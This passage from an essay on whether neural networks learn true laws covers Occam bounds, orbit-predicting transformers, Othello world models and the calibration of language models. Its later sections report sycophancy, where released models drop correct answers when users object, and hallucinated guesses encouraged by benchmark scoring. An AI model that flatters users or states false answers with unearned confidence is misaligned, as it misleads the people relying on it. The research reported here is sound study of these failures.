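These results suggest an argument for trusting a trained network:

1. In training, the network came to give the right answer in a great many cases.
2. Networks favour simple rules, so this one probably follows a fairly simple rule.
3. A simple rule that fits many randomly chosen cases is probably right about nearly all other cases from the same distribution.
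4. The cases the network now faces come from that distribution.
5. So it is probably right about nearly all of them.

The second premise can be hard to establish for a particular network. A network with a million 16-bit parameters takes 16 million bits to write down. The bound is useful only if somebody can describe what the network does in far fewer bits, or if it was trained on far more than 16 million cases.

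The fourth premise is the more serious problem, because people often use networks in situations that were rare or absent in training. Suppose that every seven-bit input in training begins with 0. The rules "copy the second bit" and "copy the second bit, but reverse it if the first bit is 1" both fit the data, but they give opposite outputs for every input that begins with 1. A network will probably learn the first rule because it is simpler, but the Occam bound gives no reason to think that this rule is right. The network will be right about the new inputs only if its bias towards simplicity happens to suit the world, and nothing in the argument shows that it does.

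Mingard and colleagues argue that networks have succeeded on so many scientific problems that their biases must reflect "something deep about the structure of the natural world". This is plausible for the kinds of problem where networks have done well, but engineers chose those problems and kept the designs that worked. Teney and colleagues improved on the usual bias for some tasks, which is evidence against a general fit between that bias and the world. Inferring from past success that the bias will suit new kinds of case also uses induction to support induction.

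Others hope to justify a preference for simplicity mathematically. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Its predictions converge on the right probabilities in any world that a computer could simulate. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that this convergence justifies the preference. The predictor converges because it gives every hypothesis some weight, and the proof doesn't need simple hypotheses to have more. Which programs are short also depends on the programming language, and for any sequence of data the choice of language can change the result by any amount. No computer can carry out the predictor's calculations exactly.

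### Models that tie in training

Two networks that differ only in their random starting parameters can do equally well in training but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) drew attention to this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it leaves open which of several such networks it will produce. Mingard's networks are a small example, since they all got the same 64 answers right but learned many different functions.

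Underspecification makes it harder to tell whether one model is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) discusses medical imaging, where an earlier study had estimated that 86 per cent of classification papers ran a more than 5 per cent risk of wrongly claiming that a new model was better. That study hadn't included the differences that arise when researchers retrain the same model from another random starting point, or seed. When these differences are included, researchers need more evidence to claim that a new model is better.

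*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested whether one can train several networks from different random seeds and keep the best, as judged by certified robustness, which means having a proof that small changes to an input will not change the network's answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, the seeds that gave the most robust networks on one test set tended to do so on a second, with a correlation of at least 96.6 per cent. On a data set called Mars Frost, the correlation fell as low as 31.1 per cent, so the best network on the first test set might well not be the best on the second.

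Language models also vary with the random seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. During training, the models quickly came to agree, then diverged. Larger models later slowly converged again, but small ones did not. Agreement came sooner and more reliably for common words, and for grammatical words such as "the", than for rare words and words with more content. This is what one would expect if chance has more influence where data are scarce.

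When such models disagree, the data may therefore have left a question open. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks with the same design and training data share a bias and may all make the same mistake. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer, lists further "stress tests". Researchers can check patient groups separately, use data from a different distribution, or alter one feature of an input and see whether the answer changes as it should, but these tests can find only the failures that someone thinks to look for.

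### How selection can set a bias

Evolved learners have biases too, and selection may explain why some of them suit the world. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that an animal with an incomplete instinct can survive by learning the rest, which gives evolution time to improve the instinct. But learning takes time and leads to mistakes, so if conditions stay the same, instinct should gradually replace it. This is now called the Baldwin effect.

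Turney's *How to Shift Bias* simulates a population of 1,000 individuals that must give the right answer, 0 or 1, in each of 32 cases. Each individual inherits an answer for every case and is also taught one, which has a small chance of being wrong. It also inherits a bias strength, which is the probability that it follows its inherited answer when the two disagree. Only individuals that get all 32 answers right on a final test, which is slightly unreliable, have any fitness.

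When each taught answer had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, an individual that relied only on learning passed 53 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for one that relied only on correct inborn answers, which errors in teaching didn't affect. But the inborn answers were random at first, and individuals that followed them nearly always failed. As Baldwin's proposal implies, average bias strength fell in the early generations and rose once the inborn answers had improved. After 10,000 generations, almost all the inborn answers were correct. Average bias strength was 0.79 when 1 per cent of taught answers were wrong, but only 0.54 when 0.1 per cent were, little more than random mutation alone would produce.

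A strong bias was harmful when it came too early. When Turney started the population with an average bias strength of 0.86 and random inborn answers, the population took 559 generations to produce an individual that passed the test, compared with 5 in the original run. The population did best when he forced the bias strength to rise steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 5,000 generations.

In this model, selection gives learners a bias that suits their world. The argument from training history failed to establish this for networks. Engineers do something similar when they keep the designs that did best on earlier problems. But the right answers in Turney's simulation never changed, and every individual faced all 32 cases. If one answer had changed at the end, an individual with a bias strength of 0.79 would still have given the old answer about four times in five, even after being taught the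 new one.

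## Networks trained on planetary orbits

Planetary orbits are a well-known example of how predicting nature differs from finding its laws. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that a line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. These rules predict where a planet will be, but they don't cover tides or falling apples. Later in the century, Isaac Newton derived them from a law of force that covers all three. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

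### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star between half and five times the sun's mass. They recorded the planets' positions every week in half the systems and every six months in the rest. To turn positions into something like text, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 astronomical units (AU) wide. One AU is the average distance from the earth to the sun. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

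On systems that weren't in the training data, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Planets usually don't move far between observations, so simply predicting that a planet would stay put would account for about 99.8 per cent of its variation around its average position, judging by the errors in the paper. But the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's would be, and still roughly 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

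### Asking the network for forces

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force, giving it the right answer for 1 per cent of the positions in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other positions were poor.

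They then trained it to predict the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on another 1,000. To find out what law its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five random samples of the answers produced five different formulas, including these two:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

None of the five formulas was Newton's law, and three left out distance. The method can recover Newton's law, and did so every time when applied to the outputs of a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

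Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. A weaker conclusion seems safer. The network's answers clearly didn't follow Newton's law, but they may not have followed any other law either, since symbolic regression returns some formula even when no short one fits well. If m₁ is in solar masses, the first formula above is practically constant, because no simulated planet had more than a thousandth of the sun's mass.

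A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network might not have been able to learn it from positions. It didn't need to, because Vafa and colleagues gave it the force at two moments in each test system, and only the distance changes within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body noticeably moves the other. The formula from that network, F ∝ m₁ ÷ e^r, was wrong too.

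### How the inductive-bias probe works

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive-bias probe. It reveals a network's inductive bias by showing how the network extrapolates from a few examples. The probe works as follows:

1. Choose a theory of the subject and use it to assign a state to every input. In Newton's theory, the state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
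2. Make up 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the right answer depends only on the state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each task.
4. Give every copy the same new inputs and compare its answers for pairs of inputs.
5. Check whether inputs with the same state get the same answers across the tasks, and whether inputs with different states usually get different ones.

In the board game Othello, for instance, players can often reach the same position by two different sequences of moves. If each task assigns every position a 0 or a 1, a copy that works out the position will give the same answer for both sequences, even if that answer is wrong.

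The orbit network did badly on this test. It often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with very similar states.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello and on a walker that moves along a line of up to five positions. The moves these networks preferred were nearly all legal. The table gives some of the networks' scores on the probe, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time.

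| Network | Treats the same state alike | Tells different states apart |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, line of five positions | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, line of five positions | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer trained on Othello games | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer with no Othello training | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Learning to play legal Othello moves didn't improve the transformer's scores on the probe, but it did help with new tasks about the board. After training to identify which colour had more tiles, the network already trained on Othello moves was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch. It had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe's scores don't reflect.

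This may be partly because different boards often allow the same legal moves. The Othello transformer scored 0.63 at telling boards apart when their legal moves differed, but only 0.46 when their legal moves were the same. When Vafa and colleagues trained another type of network to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had some wrong tiles but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. This fits Dalla Riva's theorem, since a network doesn't need to tell apart boards with the same legal moves to choose a legal next move.

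Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them. They asked it to fill in the missing numbers, without telling it that the numbers were forces. Someone who suspected an inverse-square law could have checked by multiplying each known number by the square of the distance, which gives nearly the same result each time. Most of the models' answers were poor. Newton's law had presumably appeared many times in their training text, but the models failed to apply it to these numbers. The experiment was small, and newer models may do better.

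*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) gives language models the harder task of finding the laws of simulated worlds whose physics differs from ours. In one two-dimensional world, a model worked out that gravity weakened in proportion to distance, not to its square. But its explanation, which scored 4 out of 10, missed a steady northward push and treated all 26 particles as sources of gravity when only one was.

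### Predicting orbits without a force law

A network can predict orbits well without knowing any force law, because planets move smoothly. Consider a planet on a circular orbit like the earth's, observed once a week. Let x₀ be its latest position, x₁ the one before, and x₂ the one before that. Here are three ways to guess where it will be next week:

| Rule | Predicted position | Error |
|---|---|---|
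| The planet stays put | x₀ | 0.12 AU |
| It repeats its last step | 2x₀ − x₁ | 0.014 AU |
| Its step also changes as it did last time | 3x₀ − 3x₁ + x₂ | 0.002 AU |

The third rule's error is only about an eighth of the width of a bin, although the rule doesn't mention the sun.

Rules like these fail when the observations are six months apart, because the planet is then on the other side of the sun. But Kepler's description still works. If the sun is at the origin, every point (x, y) on a planet's ellipse satisfies

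r = p − ax − by

where r is the planet's distance from the sun. Three positions are enough to find the three constants p, a and b, and therefore the whole ellipse. The equal-areas rule then gives the planet's place on the ellipse at any later time. This calculation doesn't use mass or force.

Kepler's rules described the simulated planets exactly, because Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated the positions from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. Newton's law implies the same ellipses, so a network could have predicted the positions without error by learning either the law or Kepler's rules. The training task therefore couldn't favour the law over the rules.

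### How context length affects what a network learns

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *From Kepler to Newton* that transformers learn something like Kepler's rules, and worked out how to push them towards Newton's law. They used linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal values. R² measures how accurate the estimates are, with 1 being perfect.

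Liu and colleagues first found a problem with the bins. A network starts with a random set of numbers for each bin, and those numbers don't show that bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours. Even after training, the original orbit network had only a rough map of space, with an R² of 0.86 for each coordinate. A network that can't measure distances accurately will struggle to find a law that depends on them. They got better maps by using fewer bins, and avoided the problem altogether by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

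When positions were given as ordinary numbers instead of bins, small errors built up until the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues mostly fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the networks to handle slightly wrong inputs. These networks predicted orbits more accurately than those that used bins, but still didn't represent the force precisely.

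What made the difference was how many past positions the network could use:

| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given 100 of a planet's past positions can fit an ellipse and continue it, but a network given only two has to work out the next position from the planet's present position and recent motion, and a force law helps with this. The networks given more positions made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Choosing the network with the most accurate long-range predictions would therefore have meant choosing one that represented the force less precisely.

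Limiting a network to two positions may not work as well in general. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, every star pulled equally strongly, so two positions were enough to determine the orbit. In the original study, the stars had different masses, and a network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly a star of unknown mass pulls.

### Reading a network or retraining it

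Linear probes and the inductive-bias probe measure different things. Researchers had already encountered this problem in work on the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that learned to continue lists of moves without seeing a board. A second, small network could predict the positions of the tiles from the transformer's internal values. When the researchers altered those values to represent a different board, the transformer's moves sometimes changed to match.

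Linear probes had done poorly at recovering the board until *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network labels tiles as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, linear probes could recover the board too. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), this line of research found that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

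An earlier study by Vafa and others, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), instead tested the behaviour of transformers trained on New York taxi routes, and another trained on random walks through the city's streets. Two routes that end at the same junction should allow the same onward journeys. The random-walk network scored 100 per cent on this when tested on only the next step, but 50 per cent on longer continuations. It produced legal next turns without having a consistent map.

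The same study found that the Othello result depended on the training games. When the researchers replaced some of a network's moves with other legal ones, a network trained on synthetic games still played almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games failed at once. Good players avoid most legal moves, so championship games probably cover too few positions for a network to learn the whole board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to several other types of language model and claims more direct evidence that they learn the board.

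Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit study in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, but left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from it. On 50 test sets from outside the training distribution, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for forces read directly from the positions. When they retrained the whole network to predict forces, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation was only 0.05. They concluded that the network had already learned some physics and that the retraining had destroyed it.

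This is good evidence that the network contained information about the force, but the network didn't contain Newton's law in a clean form. The probe's average error was about 25 per cent, and symbolic regression on its readings returned a 1/r² term plus an extra term that depended on distance and the star's mass. Internò and colleagues attribute the problem partly to retraining data in which every star had the same mass. That explanation applies to the experiment on our own solar system, but Vafa and colleagues report that the stars in their 9,000 simulated systems had different masses, and the network failed there too.

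Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues studied networks that predicted simulated supernova explosions badly. A linear probe on an unchanged network estimated the energy with an average error of 140 per cent. Retraining reduced the error to 18 per cent, apparently because the network learned to estimate energy during the test.

A network may not use a quantity even if a probe can read it from the network's internal values. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested this with energy, which stays constant as a frictionless pendulum swings. A linear probe could read the energy perfectly from a network that predicted the pendulum's next state. Liao and Cao then replaced the part of the network's internal values that represented energy with the corresponding part from a different swing. The prediction hardly changed. But when they trained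 an extra output to report how high the pendulum would swing, the same replacement changed that output as expected.

Liao and Cao found a similar but weaker pattern for a planet's energy. A network might store energy in several places, so replacing one copy could have little effect even if the network uses the others. They didn't test force, so it is unclear whether the networks that had access to only two positions use the force they represent.

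### When networks do find the law

Some networks have recovered physical laws with more help from their designers, who already knew something about the form of those laws. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a graph network, which passes messages between pairs of objects, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits. Its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) explains that the messages in such networks naturally correspond to forces, so symbolic regression can turn them into a readable law. *Autonomous Emergence of Hamiltonian in Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports that a network with built-in rotational symmetry learned the energy function of a simulated magnetic material from snapshots alone.

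Training on a wider range of tasks might also help a network learn Newton's laws. Liu points out in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that continuing an ellipse works for planets but fails for chaotic motion, whereas Newton's laws cover both. Similarly, in simulations by Berke and colleagues, creatures with more varied goals evolved more truthful perception.

However, the relevance of the tasks matters as well as their number. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), a transformer trained on eight tasks with whole numbers learned from 20 examples to give the number before a given one, and was right 72 per cent of the time. One trained on four tasks was right less than 1 per cent of the time. But learning from so few examples worked best when the earlier training had included a closely related task.

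Peirce thought that a mind that develops under a law will come to find the ideas in that law natural. Every orbit in these experiments obeyed Newton's law, yet networks trained on them usually learned something else that predicted the orbits just as well. The data made it possible to learn the law, but whether a network did so depended on what its task required and on its inductive bias.

Real planets do pull on one another, and the effects can be noticeable. In the 1840s, astronomers used Newton's law to explain why Uranus was straying from its predicted path, which led them to Neptune. If the simulations had included these pulls, a network that relied on ellipses would have made errors that training could reduce. It might then have learned Newton's law, or just a set of corrections to the ellipses.

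## Language models: what training on text and on approval rewards

The orbit networks were scored the same way throughout their training, but developers usually train a language model in several stages and score each stage differently. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which produces a base model. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. During post-training, the model may learn from sample conversations, from people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and from problems whose answers a program can check. Each of these scores is related to truth in a different way.

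### What predicting text requires a model to distinguish

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, it gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 2 bits for a probability of 1/4.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, extends his theorem about perception to this kind of training. He assumes that what people write depends on the state of the world, and that a model keeps some of those states apart and merges others. If the model makes the best predictions its encoding allows, then

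average loss = unavoidable uncertainty + cost of merging

The unavoidable uncertainty is what someone who knew the exact state of the world still couldn't predict about the next token. The loss from merging states measures how far the prediction for each state differs from the average prediction for the states merged with it. As with perception, this loss is zero only if the model merges no states that differ in ways that matter for its task, here predicting the training text.

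Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed. When people answer the question "Is the bridge open?", they write "yes" with probability 0.9 if it is open and 0.1 if it is closed, and otherwise write "no". A model that distinguishes the two states can reach an average loss of 0.47 bits on that token, which is above zero because people sometimes answer wrongly. A model that merges them can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. Merging the states therefore adds about 0.53 bits to the loss on that token. But if the difference affects the next token in only one context in 1,000, merging adds an average of only about 0.0005 bits per token.

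Such a small increase in loss may not be enough to preserve the distinction. Dalla Riva considers a model that is also penalized for complexity. Splitting a group of merged states in two is then worthwhile only if it reduces the average loss by more than β × h, where β is the weight of the complexity penalty and h is the number of bits needed to say which half a state belongs to. For two equally likely states, h is 1 bit, so the model should keep the open and closed bridge apart only if β is below about 0.0005. The bridge may matter more to a driver than everything in the other 999 contexts, but the loss depends only on how often the difference shows and how much it affects the text.

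Dalla Riva tested these ideas on very small transformers. In one experiment, the "states of the world" were languages. Models trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish less well. They did worst on the Voynich manuscript, which nobody has deciphered, and disagreed with one another most about it. These results fit the theory, but almost any theory of learning would predict them.

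His experiment with computer code is more informative. He trained models on programs in Lisp, a language full of nested brackets, and measured how much more predictable correctly bracketed code was to them than the same code with its brackets shuffled. When he removed every bracket from the training code, the difference was about zero. It rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the training code had brackets and to 0.78 when all of it did. Nobody had labeled the code as correct or incorrect, so the models learned something about correctness just by predicting text.

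The theorem identifies the encodings with the lowest loss, but it doesn't show that training will find one of them. Dalla Riva also says the theorem isn't about honesty, calibration or understanding. A model could distinguish every relevant state and still write something false.

### Predicting what people get wrong

One reason is that people write false things. Suppose eight out of ten texts about whether bats can see wrongly say they can't. The best prediction gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of about 0.7 bits. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of about 5.3 bits. On this question, training on text would strongly penalise a model for always predicting the truth.

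Pretraining also favours learning the truth, because what zoologists write is usually accurate. A model that recognises a zoology textbook can predict it better if it has learned the fact as well as the misconception. Which one it repeats depends on the kind of writing the prompt resembles.

Some theories of hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, don't refer to truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains a framework by the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates only when it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, and any mistake it repeats from Wikipedia counts as a fact. This definition may be convenient for proving theorems, but a low rate of hallucination in this sense doesn't mean that a model is usually right.

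*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, argues that training would produce errors even if the data contained none. One of its examples is a question about Kalai's birthday. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date can do no better than spread its probability over the days of the year. But a model writes by picking tokens according to their probabilities, so unless "I don't know" is a likely continuation, it will name a day and almost certainly be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year.

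### Why base models tend to be well calibrated

A base model often says false things, but its probabilities can be a good guide to how often it will be right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose that when a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 70 per cent, that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Lowering the probability to 60 per cent would reduce the model's loss by about 0.03 bits per question. If the model can easily learn this correction, training should already have made it.

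To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues asked models each question 50 times and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, harder factual questions and two sets of math problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and less accurate models were no worse calibrated than more accurate ones.

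This explanation requires that a model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. A model that works through a mathematical problem step by step usually can't do this. As expected, base models were less well calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned first. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but made up too small a share of the 50 answers.

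This is a real form of truth-tracking, since the models' confidence varied with whether they were right. But training calibrates a model to text, which only sometimes matches the facts. Text usually matches the facts on trivia such as the capital of France, because most people who write the answer down get it right. However, a model that matched the text perfectly would be 80 per cent confident that bats are blind, which is false.

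### When guessing beats "I don't know"

A model that can estimate its own uncertainty could report it, but the usual tests discourage this. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, citing Kalai and colleagues, most benchmarks give no points for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so it should always guess. Developers who train on such scores, or use them to choose between models, will favour models that guess.

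A penalty for wrong answers changes this, for the same reason that a costly false alarm justifies waiting for stronger evidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. The model that is 30 per cent confident now expects

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

and should abstain. In general, if c is the probability that an answer is right and k is the penalty for a wrong one, answering is worthwhile when

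c − (1 − c)k > 0

Setting the penalty k to t ÷ (1 − t) makes models answer only when their confidence c exceeds a threshold t, because the condition for answering becomes c ÷ (1 − c) > t ÷ (1 − t), which holds exactly when c is greater than t. A threshold of 75 per cent requires a penalty of 3, and 90 per cent requires 9.

The penalty works as intended only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90 per cent confident but right half the time will keep answering under a penalty of 3 and lose an average of 1 point per question. The penalty still rewards better calibration, whereas under the usual marking the model would lose nothing by being overconfident.

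### Learning from approval

Many developers also train models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that this second model scores highly. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Either way, training favours a true answer over a false one only if people tend to prefer it.

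People often prefer to hear that they are right. Sharma and colleagues analyzed preference data from the AI company Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). A model that agrees with users even when the evidence contradicts them is called sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after the model became too flattering to be reliable.

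Training on approval doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers to a false claim agree with it. Training towards higher scores will make agreement more common if 40 per cent of the best-scoring answers agree, and should make it rarer if only 10 per cent do. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, also stresses that the direction of the change depends on bias in the comparisons.

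### Where sycophancy enters

Researchers have disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) think they disagree partly because earlier studies counted how often a model changed its answer, which depends on both how firmly it held the answer and how strongly the user influenced it. They measured the two separately in 13 versions of open models, taken from five families at different stages of training. Most had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

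Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". If a model at first gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.1, its own answer leads by ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. A suggestion that reduces this lead by 1.5 leaves the answer unchanged, but it would overturn an answer with a lead of 1. Post-training made the leads about two to twenty times larger. The later models therefore changed their answers less often, even when a suggestion reduced their leads by just as much.

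Base models' answers already depended on who made a suggestion. A professor's suggestion influenced them more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues compared base models with their released versions on ten such differences between suggestions, across four sets of questions, and the difference went in the same direction in both versions in 196 of 200 cases. Simply naming an option accounted for some of the influence. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half as much effect as a professor's endorsement.

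The pattern differed when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues used the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason or alternative answer. The three base models that could be tested this way mostly kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held most loosely, and they dropped between 6 and 52 per cent even of the fifth they held most firmly.

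Naming an alternative answer had a larger effect. When "I think the answer is X" came before the model answered, the post-trained models followed it on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they had got right, compared with 61 to 100 per cent when it came afterwards. Every post-trained version of one model, OLMo-2, gave up all of its most firmly held answers, while the released version of Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter of its own.

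A student who is unsure of an answer should take a professor's opinion seriously, and *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that some of a model's conformity may likewise come from uncertainty. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) first assesses whether the user's claim is valid, to separate appropriate agreement from agreement with something the model should have corrected. But uncertainty can't explain why some models abandon firm answers as readily as tentative ones. If these models were treating the user's remark as evidence, firm answers should be harder to overturn.

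Approval can't be the only cause either. In the Tülu-3 family, models were most likely to give way after training on sample conversations, before any training on preferences. DPO, a form of preference training, then made them less likely to give way. In OLMo-2, the tendency grew at each stage of training. These experiments used fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so the rates may be quite different for the largest current systems.

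### What post-training does to confidence

Post-training also tends to worsen calibration. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared base models with their released versions on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0.48 means a gap of 48 percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, released | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, released |
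|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The released models were about as accurate as before but far more confident. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, average confidence rose from around 40 per cent to over 90 per cent.

These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they don't show which stage is responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model and found that the version trained on sample conversations was still fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with DPO was significantly worse. Training on sample conversations uses the same loss as pretraining, which penalises misplaced confidence, while DPO uses a different loss.

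Rewarding a model for its best answer can make it overconfident. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4, and earns 1 point whenever it is right. If it picks answers according to those probabilities, it earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points. If it always picks A, it earns an average of 0.6. Training for points therefore pushes its probability for A towards 1, even though A is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

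Other signs suggest that a released model's confidence is a poor guide to truth. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base model to how a question was worded. An answer is no more likely to be true because the model gave it or because the question was worded a certain way.

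Some of this overconfidence can be removed without losing accuracy. Hu and colleagues did so by blending the parameters of base and released models, without any further training. For Llama-3.1-8B, a blend that was nine-tenths the released model had a calibration error of 0.074 on a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 0.198 for the released model itself, and was slightly more accurate.

### Answers that a program can check

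For many problems in mathematics and coding, developers can have a program check the answer instead of relying on approval. A wrong answer then gets no reward, even if it is flattering. This score is more directly connected with truth than the others in this section, but only for the problems it covers. Practice at algebra, for example, gives a model no evidence about anyone's birthday. And if the program checks only the final answer, bad reasoning that happens to reach it gets full marks.

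Training on checkable answers doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. It gives a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess made with 30 per cent confidence is still worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also applies to models that reason or search for information, and that the latest models of 2025 still hallucinated. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect good calibration after such training, though it doesn't rule it out.

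One remedy is to score the model's stated confidence too. Suppose a model states a confidence of c and loses the square of the difference between c and the result, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, its average loss is

0.6 × (1 − c)² + 0.4 × c²

This is lowest when c is exactly 0.6, so the model does best by stating its true rate of success.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after they reason, and rewards calibration as well as correct answers. It achieved the best trade-off of the methods compared on a 7-billion-parameter model, and was among the best calibrated on a 30-billion-parameter model. This shows that post-training can reward calibration if developers choose to measure it. But the method needs a reliable way to check answers, which is hardest to provide for the disputed questions where an honest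 statement of confidence would be most useful.

### Looking for truth inside a model

A model may represent the truth even when it says something else. Some researchers test for this by training linear probes, like those used on the orbit networks, to separate true statements from false ones. The weights a probe learns define a direction in the space of the model's internal values. If a direction found with statements about cities also separated true from false statements about chemistry, that would suggest the model represents truth in a fairly general way.

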